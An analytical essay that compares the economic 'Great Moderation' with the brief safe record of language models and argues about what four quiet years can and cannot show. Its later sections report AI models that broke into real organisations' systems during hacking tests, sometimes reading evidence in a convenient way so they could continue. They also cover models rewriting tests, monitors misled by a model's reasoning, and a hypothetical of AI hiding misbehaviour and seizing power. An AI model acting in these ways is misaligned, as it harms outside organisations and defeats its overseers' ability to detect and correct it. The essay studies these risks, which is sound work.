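American output shrank by nearly 8 percent in the second quarter of 2020, an annual rate of about 28 percent, when governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19. It grew by almost as much in the next quarter. The fall was 17 standard deviations below average by the volatility of 1984 to 2007, and nearly 8 by the higher volatility of the years before 1984. Under a bell curve fitted to the years before 1984, a fall this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred trillion quarters, so a return to that earlier volatility cannot explain 2020 either.

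Economists who estimate models on data that include 2020 have to decide what to do with it. One option is to treat the pandemic as an outlier. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) follows a method that Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed in 2022, which multiplies the normal size of the shocks by a factor s from the start of the pandemic:

e(t) = s(t) · σ · ε(t)

Here σ is the normal standard deviation of the shocks, and ε(t) is a random draw with a standard deviation of 1. Before the pandemic, s is 1. In one version, s jumps and its excess over 1 then decays at a constant rate. If s jumps to 17 and the excess halves every quarter, s runs 17, 9, 5, 3, 2, 1.5, and shocks are almost back to their normal size within two years. With s at 17, a fall of 17 normal standard deviations counts as a shock of only 1, so the quarter barely affects the model's other estimates. In the euro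 area, the estimated s spiked in the first half of 2020 and rose again in early 2021, and a smooth decay would miss that second rise.

The other option is to treat the pandemic as a break. *MSTest* (2024), which presents software for testing how many regimes a series contains, mentions work that puts known breaks in average growth at both the Great Moderation and the pandemic. An economist could do the same for volatility, and the choice would greatly affect forecasts. With a standard deviation of 0.5, growth should stay within about 1 percentage point of its average in 19 quarters out of 20, but with the standard deviation of 2020 to 2022, that range widens to more than 6 points either way.

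Quarterly data since then support the outlier. The first three figures in the table come from Gadea-Rivas and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from the official growth rates in the FRED database and rounded to the nearest tenth.

| Period | Standard deviation of quarterly growth |
|---|---|
| 1953 to early 1984 | 1.12 |
| Spring 1984 to 2007 | 0.50 |
| 2008 to 2013 | 0.80 |
| 2014 to 2019 | 0.4 |
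| 2020 to 2022 | 3.3 |
| 2023 to autumn 2025 | 0.4 |

In the eleven quarters from early 2023 to autumn 2025, annualized growth stayed between about −0.6 and 4.7 percent. If the standard deviation had still been 1.12, the chance of eleven quarters this calm would have been well under 1 percent. The comparison slightly overstates the calm, because there was no recession in those quarters.

The standard search for a break is not yet much help because it excludes dates near each end of the sample. With data starting in 1953 and 15 percent of the sample excluded at each end, it could not date a break to the beginning of 2020 until 2032. With 10 percent excluded at each end, it could do so from late 2027.

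How extreme 2020 looks also depends on how far back the record goes. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) places the pandemic among the largest peaks in the volatility of American output, alongside the end of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. For Britain, its pandemic estimate is far higher than any earlier one in the sample. However, *A Millennium of UK Business Cycles* (2025), which uses many centuries of British data, finds that output and inflation were far more volatile before 1700 than during the pandemic and its aftermath. Britain before 1700 had harvest failures and plague, so 2020 was still a major shock for a modern economy.

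The American model in the first of these papers includes a spread, a gap between interest rates that tends to widen under financial stress. Shocks to output and inflation became smaller after about 1980, but shocks to the spread appear to have become larger. This fits the view that calm in the wider economy can coexist with, or even encourage, financial instability.

### The return of inflation

Inflation stayed low through the Great Recession and the decade after it, but by 2022 low inflation looked like the part of the moderation that had failed. Global inflation peaked at nearly 8 percent in the middle of that year, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, the surge was the worst since the 1970s.

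At Jackson Hole in August 2022, Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, asked central bankers whether the pandemic and the war had ended the moderation. In *Monetary Policy and the Great Volatility*, Schnabel (2022) reported that output growth in the euro area had been about five times as volatile over the previous two years as at the peak of the Great Recession, when volatility was already about four times its average since 2000. Inflation had also become more volatile than in the 1970s.

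She expected both measures to fall once the extreme quarters dropped out of the data, but she thought the shocks of the coming years would be larger, more frequent and more persistent. Two things that had absorbed shocks during the moderation were weakening. Globalisation had supplied so much labour and production capacity that strong demand seldom raised prices for long, and energy supply had been able to respond to demand. Oil producers outside the OPEC cartel had expanded after the 1970s, cutting its share of the world market from 53 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1985, and American shale had later added more supply. War, trade barriers and the move away from fossil fuels now threatened both globalisation and this flexible energy supply, and climate change was causing further shocks.

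Schnabel argued that if luck had turned, policy mattered more, and that central banks should raise interest rates forcefully even if jobs were lost, because underestimating how long inflation will last does more harm than overestimating it. She did not predict that volatility would stay high, but others did. Axios' *The new Jackson Hole consensus* (2022) summed up the mood of the meeting in its subtitle, that a more volatile world was "here to stay". In 2001, Blanchard and Simon had used the same phrase about longer expansions. Both forecasts closely followed the experience of the most recent years.

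### Stracca's 37 economies

Three years later the European Central Bank published a more reassuring account of inflation, *The Great Moderation at 40* (Stracca, 2025). It compared 37 advanced economies from 1986 to 2021 on average inflation and on how much inflation and growth varied. Countries with better general institutions did better. Central bank independence, an inflation target and the choice of exchange-rate system made no significant difference.

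With only 37 countries, Stracca could not put every candidate explanation into one regression, so he used Bayesian model averaging. This means running regressions on many combinations of factors, giving more weight to those that explain the data well with few factors, and checking which factors matter throughout. The quality of institutions mattered in every specification he tried, even among countries that shared the euro and therefore a central bank. It mattered less for average inflation where inflation had already been stable.

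This undercuts the consensus Gieve found in London in 2006, that central-bank design played a leading part in the moderation. It does not show that monetary policy was unimportant, because most rich countries had converged on similar policies by the 1990s, and a comparison between countries cannot detect the effect of something they all share. Stracca himself describes the moderation as collective learning, around the mid-1980s, about how to control inflation without tying money to gold.

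The same limitation affects Stracca's reading of 2022. Inflation rose most in countries that relied on imports from Russia, probably of gas, especially where growth after the pandemic was strong, and the quality of institutions played no significant role. He concluded that specific supply problems had caused the surge and that the moderation had not reversed. But suppose inflation rose by 5 points everywhere, plus a tenth of a point for each 1% of its energy that a country bought from Russia. Comparing countries would reveal the tenth of a point, but not where the 5 points came from or whether they would recur. His evidence explains why Europe's gas importers suffered more than others, but it supports his conclusion about the moderation only if the shared part of the surge was also temporary.

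His dates for when inflation first settled down also vary more than collective learning would suggest. The blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces them in *Great Moderation at 40*: 1983 for Japan, 1984 for the United States, Britain and Germany, 1987 for France and Italy, 1993 for Sweden, and 2010 for Canada. Canada adopted an inflation target in 1991 and had inflation near 2 percent for most of the years after, so the test probably failed for Canada. The data end in 2021, so the test could not find a new break in the surge.

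### Did the surge fade?

In *One Global Shock, Many Inflation Paths*, Imam and Poghosyan (2026) of the IMF studied 130 economies from 2015 to 2024. They agreed with Stracca on one point, that formal institutions explain little of why some economies suffered more than others. A country's past inflation and the size of its own energy-price rise accounted for most of the differences. They suggest that people who have lived through high inflation are quicker to treat a price rise as permanent and to demand higher wages.

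Imam and Poghosyan also estimated, for 70 economies, how much of a rise in energy prices reached overall inflation after one quarter, two quarters and so on. The effect was stronger and longer-lasting after the pandemic than before, though weaker in countries with an inflation target. This bears on claim 2 (that the process had changed) because it suggests a change in how shocks propagated as well as in their size. But firms may absorb small cost increases and pass on large ones. If so, the estimated effect would rise after an unusually large shock even though firms had not changed. Imam and Poghosyan warn against reading their results as causal.

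Imam and Poghosyan's policy brief *One global shock, many inflation paths* reached the opposite conclusion to Stracca's, and they repeated the argument in a VoxEU column in June 2026. They wrote that supply shocks may keep coming and that the low inflation of the moderation was perhaps "the exception, not the rule". In most economies, inflation had fallen from its peak but had not fully returned to its earlier pattern.

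The record of past surges supports some of that caution. *One Hundred Inflation Shocks* (2026) covers more than 100 episodes in 56 countries since the 1970s. Countries brought inflation back down within five years in only 60 percent of these episodes, and those successes took more than three years on average. In most of the failures, inflation fell at first, then levelled off too high or rose again. More than 60 of the episodes followed the oil crises of 1973 to 1979, before most central banks had learned to respond firmly to inflation, so the failure rate should be lower today.

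US inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target in every year from 2021 to 2025. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figures, consumer prices rose by 4.7 percent in 2021, 8.0 in 2022, 4.1 in 2023, 2.9 in 2024 and 2.7 in 2025. Then oil prices jumped again, and inflation reached 3.3 percent in March 2026, according to econjared's *Is Inflation Stuck In A Higher Gear For Good?*. That is far below the peak but above the target.

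### The four claims in late 2026

For output, claim 1 (that fluctuations were smaller in the sample) now depends on the measure used. From spring 1984 to autumn 2025, the standard deviation of quarterly growth is about 1.0, almost as high as before 1984. Without the two extreme quarters of 2020, it is about 0.6. An economist who looked only at the first figure would conclude that the moderation had vanished, although most quarters remained as calm as in the 1990s.

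Claim 2 holds for ordinary quarters, since four decades of small fluctuations are hard to attribute to luck. Claim 3, that the change would last, has also held up better than Stock and Watson feared in 2002. Volatility in ordinary quarters returned to its low level after both the financial crisis and the pandemic. Economists have not settled why, so this record is a weaker guide to the next decade than it would be if they knew the cause.

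Claim 4, that severe downturns had become rare, has failed. By Gordon's count, two of the eight American recessions from the Second World War to 1982 were severe. Since 1984 there have been four recessions, and two of those, in 2007 to 2009 and in 2020, cut output more than any other since quarterly records began in 1947. Between these two periods of roughly equal length, the number of mild recessions fell from six to two, as smaller swings implied, but the number of severe ones stayed at two. The 2020 recession counts even though a virus caused it, because a forecast that deep recessions will be rare has to cover whatever might cause them.

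The standard deviation of the annual American inflation rate was about 3.0 points from 1970 to 1983, 0.9 from 1984 to 2007 and 1.9 from 2021 to 2025, so the surge of the 2020s reversed nearly half of the improvement. Claim 4 held up better for inflation than for output, with one serious outbreak in about forty years. The way the surge ended gives some support to claim 2. Inflation came down without a recession like that of 1981 to 1982, and the Federal Reserve paper reports that longer-term inflation expectations stayed anchored throughout. People in the 1970s had less reason to trust that prices would settle.

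Claim 3 is still unresolved for inflation. If the rate returns to about 2 percent once oil prices settle, Stracca's reading will look right. If it stays near 3 percent with small swings, economists will disagree about whether a return to low volatility around a higher average counts as a moderation.

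## 2019 to 2026: how the early record of language models has been read

Language models also have a calm record, though a much shorter one than the American economy had by 2007. A language model is a program that learns, by processing an enormous amount of writing, to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Deployment means giving people outside the company that built a model access to it, either by publishing the model or by offering it as an online service.

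From 2019 to 2026 companies deployed steadily more capable models to more people, and none of the models caused a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic or a loss of human control over AI. Some people concluded from this benign record only that the models of the day were safe enough to use, while others drew conclusions about future models. The record also includes cases, disclosed by several companies in the summer of 2026, in which their models broke into real organisations' computers during tests.

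### GPT-2 and the first nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage with a page or more of fairly coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It instead published a version less than a tenth of the size, and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

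OpenAI then published larger versions one after another, an approach it called staged release. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Before releasing the second version in May, OpenAI considered whether anyone had misused the first, how easily people could produce convincing text with the new one, how soon others could build something similar, and what experts suspected about uses that nobody could observe.

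In November, nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its reasons also included a study in which researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size and 6.07 for a smaller one, so publishing it added little risk beyond that of the versions already public. However, extremism researchers had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on.

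OpenAI's conclusion covered only GPT-2. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that AI researchers would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that they had to create examples where none existed.

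### From developers to a billion users

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers build products on its models through an online interface. In a 2022 review of the first two years, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By OpenAI's counts, it had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and the company had 1.2 billion by September 2026.

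The number of users overstates how much people have relied on these systems. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a study of American adults in August 2024. The study found that 40 percent had used generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A billion people asking for recipes and help with letters test a model in many ways, but they rarely give it control of anything important.

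### Deployment as a way to learn

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* reinterpreted the company's early caution. It describes two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, might arrive. If AGI comes as a sudden leap, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities justify. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It called this iterative deployment and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

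This argument requires the next model to resemble the current one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. The current models don't have to be safe, because a company can also learn from their failures. OpenAI acknowledged that the lessons might not carry over, describing what it had learned from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It warned against assuming that present training methods would produce alignment (behaviour that matches what people intend) without further work. It also expected that it might one day limit some models to trusted users, or release only the tools a model had developed.

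Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports the objections of Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release. In 2019 many academic researchers had called OpenAI's concerns overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Brundage thought the company was now siding with those critics and misrepresenting its reasons for caution. He said that none of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly, and that GPT-2's staged release was an early case of iterative deployment. In its 2019 posts, OpenAI justified the caution by the danger of misuse and never mentioned a sudden leap, which supports his account.

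He was more worried about the burden of proof. He said the new account implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and could otherwise keep releasing models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative questioned whether the lessons would carry over. He argued that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ a great deal from their predecessors.

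### Forecasts about the models to come

The writer Rohit Krishnan drew on the calm most directly in *The AI vibe shift*, a 2025 essay in Freethink. He suggested that people had become less afraid of AI partly because of "the lack of ill effects over the past year", despite a constant stream of new models. Two years earlier, policymakers had treated models trained with more than a certain amount of computation as potentially dangerous. Companies had since passed that threshold, some with models anyone could download, and several Chinese developers had released large models with little safety training by 2023 standards, but no worldwide wave of hacking had followed.

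This is better evidence than a mere absence of disasters, because people had named a danger point in advance and nothing terrible happened after models passed it. But the American threshold of 2023 was a level at which companies had to report to the government, not a forecast that a model above it would do harm.

Krishnan had other reasons for expecting things to go on well. He argued that people adjust to new technology at human speed, that energy, money and coordination limit how fast it can spread, and that engineers fix faults as they find them. He noted that nobody would drive a car that sometimes blew up, however fast it was. He also recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had warned in 1955 that the world would be too small for the weapons of 1980, and that the catastrophe did not happen. He took this to show only that advanced technology does not inevitably lead to catastrophe,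 and he granted that nobody could prove the future safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast much further ahead. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, mainly because institutions are slow to adopt new technology. Hospitals and other organisations that do dangerous work have good reason to be slow. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed highly accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such disappointments, together with regulation, hold back the use of AI where mistakes do the most harm.

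They apply similar reasoning to the fear that an AI system might do something disastrous that nobody wanted. An organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has handled less important ones reliably. If someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, the owner will shut it down and the maker will redesign it.

The obvious difficulty is that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly with the help of AI. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the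 Earth until further measurements resolved the doubt. They also say that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on the others, so their forecast could be right about the most likely future and still leave the size of the tail risk unknown.

Some alignment researchers became more hopeful because of how models had turned out to fail. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He judged that what developers had learned in recent years made it seem less likely that AI systems would secretly work towards taking power. Current models are sometimes dishonest, ignore instructions and exploit loopholes, but their failures are nearly always related to the task. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, but it does not pretend to work on the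 program while pursuing an unrelated plan. Barak calls this bounded misalignment.

If he is right, people can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If three monitors each miss 30 percent of a model's failures and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same failure less than 3 percent of the time. If the monitors were secretly cooperating with the model, adding more of them would not help.

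Barak argues that models have been harmless even though they are already capable enough to scheme. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan. But he says that nobody has solved alignment, and that scheming might still appear in more capable models and will become harder to test for. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink as models improve, rather than stay constant, and is optimistic that it will shrink with enough investment.

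### Misuse and break-ins

By then the record included deliberate attacks. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith 2025, in *Fortune*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, political influence, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

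The cases that surprised developers more came from their own tests. To find out how well a model can hack, testers have it try to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, a challenge called capture the flag. They usually switch off the safeguards that would make a public version refuse. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

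On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. It had been testing a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

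Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counts it as the third such case in a few weeks. Google later confirmed that one of its models had also entered real companies' systems.

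In September Anthropic published a much fuller assessment of its own cases, which by then numbered four. In each case, testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because they had set up the environment incorrectly.

| Claude model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a real security company's database | As a simulation |
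| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | As a replica of the internet, until it recognised that the internet was real |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | As an exercise that included this real company |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

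In July Anthropic called its first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence each time. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence piece by piece without the task's history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

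When the researchers reran that case, the research model continued its attack most of the time, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

The January incident, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate the cases independently. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. That is good evidence that such cases were rare in the company's own testing, but in June 2026 no incidents were known at all.

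Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Still, the company did not think it had found a new kind of failure. Each model worked alone on the task it had been given, and none tried to hide what it had done. This behavior fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment and his warning that it can do great harm in high-stakes settings. The description fits less well with how Mythos 5 answered researchers afterwards, when it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

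### Improvements

When Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. In every run where the newer models took such actions, they first stated that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

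Anthropic found that the tendency to interpret evidence conveniently had declined over successive public models, with Mythos 5 as an outlier, and that more alignment training reduced it further. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training a model can prevent deliberate misuse, but they agree that it has reduced harmful and biased answers.

Companies also improved the protections around the models. Public versions of Claude have safeguards that the test versions lacked, and Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one public version, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it had analysed in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes further changes, including closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testing partners. The British institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

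The new monitors that could block a model's actions as it worked caught the behaviour reliably. Those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Barak's argument for using several monitors assumes that they do not conspire, and these did not. But monitors that read the same misleading account are likely to make the same mistake, so a second or third would catch fewer extra failures than the arithmetic suggests.

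OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The public record therefore doesn't show how the model would have behaved with a billion users.

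## What the economic case does and does not show about a short safe record

Few writers have applied the economics of calm and crisis to AI, and most of those were not writing about its safety record. Wray, in *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, applies Minsky's view of the economy to a crash that AI might cause. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) reports simulations of markets in which AI systems trade. Ordinary volatility was similar across the simulations, but some had far larger extreme losses. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, mentions the 2008 financial crisis as a case in which new financial products let people hide risk and rewarded them for it. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, comes closest to the question of AI's safety record, with a model in which quiet years lead people to rely on AI more than is safe.

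None of these works compares the harmless record of language models with the calm before 2007. The comparison is therefore an argument from analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the two cases are.

### The four claims, applied to language models

| Claim | The economy | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fluctuations were smaller in the sample | Models in wide use have caused no catastrophe so far |
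| 2 | The process behind them had changed | Developers have learned to make models behave well |
| 3 | The change would last | More capable models will behave well too |
| 4 | Severe downturns had become rare | Catastrophes are very unlikely |

Claim 1 is true, but it covers less for language models than it did for the economy. Economists could compare the calm after 1984 with three decades of larger swings, whereas language models have no turbulent earlier period. Smaller harms did not die down either. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reported that dangerous AI incidents reached record levels in 2024. Use was also growing fast, so incidents per user may have fallen, but we can't tell from the total.

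Claim 2 has real support. Models have become much better at following instructions, and Anthropic found that extra alignment training made its models less prone to interpreting evidence in the convenient way that led to its 2026 break-ins.

Claim 3 is harder to support for AI than for the economy. The American economy of 2005 was recognisably the same one as in 1985, but next year's AI model will be a different system from this year's. Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes, compares the difficulty to studying human medicine by experimenting only on mice. The models available for testing may lack the abilities researchers most need to study, such as skilled deception.

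Claim 4 doesn't follow from the other three. A developer could cut the share of false or offensive answers every year while the chance of a disastrous action stayed the same. The short record is the only direct evidence about that chance.

### How little four quiet years can rule out

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so language models have been in mass use for about four years. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is exp(−4r), and the same formula applies to banking crises. This chance is 5 percent when 4r is about 3, or r is about 3/4. At 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with a rate as high as three catastrophes every four years.

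| True rate of catastrophes | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| Three in 4 years | 5% |
| One in 4 years | 37% |
| One in 10 years | 67% |
| One in 100 years | 96% |

Hardly anyone expects catastrophes as often as three every four years, so the record rules out almost no view that people seriously hold. It would take 30 quiet years to rule out a rate of one every ten years, and 300 to rule out one every hundred years. Someone who in 2022 thought "one every ten years" and "never" equally likely should now think "never" about 60 percent likely.

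The American economy had a longer safe record than AI has, yet its 24 years without a general banking crisis were more likely than not even if the historical rate of crises had not changed. Economists also knew roughly what that rate was, from the records of many countries over two centuries. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI catastrophes, so a person's estimate of the risk today depends almost entirely on the estimate they started with.

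A billion users do not make one safe year stronger evidence that the next will be safe. Suppose people held 60 billion conversations with language models last year and none led to a catastrophe. The same arithmetic caps the risk at 3 in 60 billion per conversation. If people hold another 60 billion conversations this year, that cap still allows three catastrophes.

Growth in use makes this worse. Suppose each conversation carries the same risk and use doubles every year, which is slower growth than ChatGPT's user numbers have seen. If the first year's use is 1 unit, the first four years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the next year brings 16. The cap is 3/15 per unit, so the record is compatible with up to 16 × 3/15 = 3.2 catastrophes in the coming year, more than four times the simple figure of 0.75.

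Conversations with one model are also not independent trials. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) deals with what happens when many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, run on the same underlying model and affect one another. The main danger then lies in the population of agents rather than in any single deployment. A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could appear at the same time in every copy that meets them, much as banks with similar Value at Risk limits all sold at once.

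The record may also be shorter than it looks, because a year in which no model could have caused a catastrophe is not evidence of safety. If only the models of the past year were capable of causing one, the record is one year long and the upper limit on the rate is three catastrophes a year.

So if people have good grounds for confidence, those grounds must come from knowing why models have behaved well.

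### Training, checking or lack of opportunity

Bernanke sorted the explanations of the economic calm into better policy, structural change and luck, and the safe record of language models has three similar possible explanations. Training may have worked, which would correspond to better policy. People may still check what models do and keep them away from the most dangerous work, which would be a structural explanation. Or models may have lacked the ability or opportunity to do great harm, which would be luck.

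If training explains the safe record, good behaviour should continue when people stop checking, provided that the training works on stronger models. If people's checks explain it, the record should last until people delegate more. If models have merely lacked the ability to do harm, it should end as they improve, however well developers have fixed the small faults.

Developers can separate these causes better than economists could, because they can change one at a time. They can compare versions of a model with more and less alignment training, switch off the safeguards, or give a model a chance to do harm. The break-ins of 2026 were an accidental experiment of this kind, because the models were running without the public safeguards. The models did harm, so training alone cannot explain why the public record is clean. Anthropic's later analysis suggests that training and outside protections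 each prevent some harm.

People often rely on several of these causes at once without noticing. Google DeepMind has made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, based on its models being unable to scheme. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues, among other objections, that the case also depends on human oversight. It assumes that staff will oversee AI systems inside the company at least as well as they oversee human employees, which the reviewers call "asserted, not demonstrated". They argue that commercial pressure favours weaker oversight and that the oversight will change over time. They also point to DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection.

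Slow adoption is another part of the structure. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy people give them. Anthropic argues that people could safely delegate more. But the gap also means the record comes mostly from use well within the models' limits, so it is weak evidence about what would happen near them.

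### When early fixes look like lasting success

Even when a model's behaviour improves, it is hard to tell whether training worked as intended, because the model could have learned either to avoid bad behaviour or to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky wrote a hypothetical story about this ambiguity.

In the story, customer service systems at first give false information or insult people. Companies train them to stop, and the problems become much rarer "as far as anyone can tell". Some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety, since nobody will buy an unsafe product.

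Later systems do scientific research and manage money. Some fake data to make their algorithms look better, and others steal from bank accounts. As before, companies train against whatever they catch, and incidents fall. When a colleague objects, an executive points to a chart on which more powerful systems have fewer incidents, and projects that a large enough one will have none. The colleague answers that the systems may have become more patient and better at hiding. Either explanation would produce the same chart, so extending it would not show which is right. By the end of the story, AI systems hold all the power.

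Karnofsky offers this scenario to illustrate the danger. He writes that his case for concern is not "anywhere near watertight" and that training by trial and error might work as intended. The scenario is useful here because the executive moves from claim 2 to claim 4 on evidence that looks strong. He has a long downward trend, as Blanchard and Simon did, and also a plausible cause.

The economy has no real counterpart to concealment by AI models, since output does not improve because economists are watching it. The nearest parallel is Rajan's fund manager, who profits from a risk that stays invisible in most years. If models can conceal things strategically, a clean record is weaker evidence than economic calm was. Most known cases so far do not appear to involve concealment. By Anthropic's account, none of the models in its own break-ins tried to hide what it had done.

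Researchers could settle the question by examining what happens inside a model. In Karnofsky's story they can do this only partly, and people who dislike the results dismiss them as unreliable.

### Whether a good record makes people check less

Minsky's argument would carry over to AI if quiet years led people to delegate more and check less, so that danger grew while the record stayed clean. Meng puts this into equations. Each person in the model has cognitive capital, meaning what they can do without AI, and cognitive debt, meaning work they did with AI that they could not reproduce or correct themselves. The ratio of total debt to total capital is the economy's leverage. People judge the risk of an AI failure from past crises:

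new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 after a quiet period)

Suppose people initially estimate the chance of a crisis at 30 percent and λ is 0.1. One quiet period lowers the estimate to 27 percent, and ten lower it to about 10 percent. As it falls, people hand over more work, their skills fade and leverage rises. In the model, the true chance of a crisis increases with leverage, so it rises while people's estimate falls.

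Meng adapts Minsky's three stages of finance to workers' use of AI. In hedge cognition, workers could do everything without AI. In speculative cognition, they need AI to keep up. In Ponzi cognition, their debt grows faster than any amount of practice could reduce it. After a failure, workers under pressure to produce may use even more AI to repair the damage.

These results depend on Meng's assumptions that cognitive debt compounds and that people learn only from the frequency of past crises. Meng acknowledges that people who understood that leverage raises the risk would not necessarily grow more confident in quiet periods. The model is also not based on data. The danger in it comes mainly from people losing skills and depending on the same AI systems, and does not require those systems to misbehave deliberately.

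Most data on whether people check less come from programming, where agents have spread fastest. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to GitHub projects during seven months of 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the share approved rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. From the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, requests for changes halved, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

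In the same projects, approval of code written by human programmers fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' submissions did not become shorter either.

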